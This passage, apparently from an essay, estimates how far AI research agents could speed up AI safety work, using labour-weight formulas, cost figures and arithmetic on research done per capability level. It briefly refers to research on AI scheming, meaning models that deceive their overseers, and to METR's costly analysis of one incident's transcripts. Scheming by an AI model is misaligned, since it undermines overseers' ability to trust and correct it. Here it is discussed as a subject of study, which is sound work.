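With the same computing power, a 3.5-fold gain in labour doubles the speed of research. If labour had a weight of 0.8 in safety research, the same gain would speed it up 2.7 times. The 0.8 is invented, but some safety research is cheap to run. The April study's best run of nine agents cost about $18,000, and each training run in the main August experiments needed only one GPU. Wen and colleagues say they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, so the easy ideas may take longer to run out than in capabilities research.

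This argument works best for experiments on small models. Scheming is mainly a worry in the most capable models, which are expensive to run. METR spent about $400,000 of credits just to analyse the transcripts of one incident. The formula also treats labour as a single quantity. Cotra describes a tenfold gain as a researcher doing everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. If agents speed up coding but not judgement, as Anthropic reported in April, research that needs more judgement gains less. For scheming research, this seems to matter more than computing power.

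If a year's worth of capability gains now takes six months, researchers have half as long to study models at each level, so they would need to work roughly twice as fast to keep up. With a speed-up of 1.6, they would complete 80% as much research on each level as before. With instant agents and 15 hours of checking, they would complete 91%. To get ahead, they would have to spend less time on checking or judgement, or add people. At the 1.6 speed-up, a quarter more researchers would make up the missing 20% and add hours for checking.
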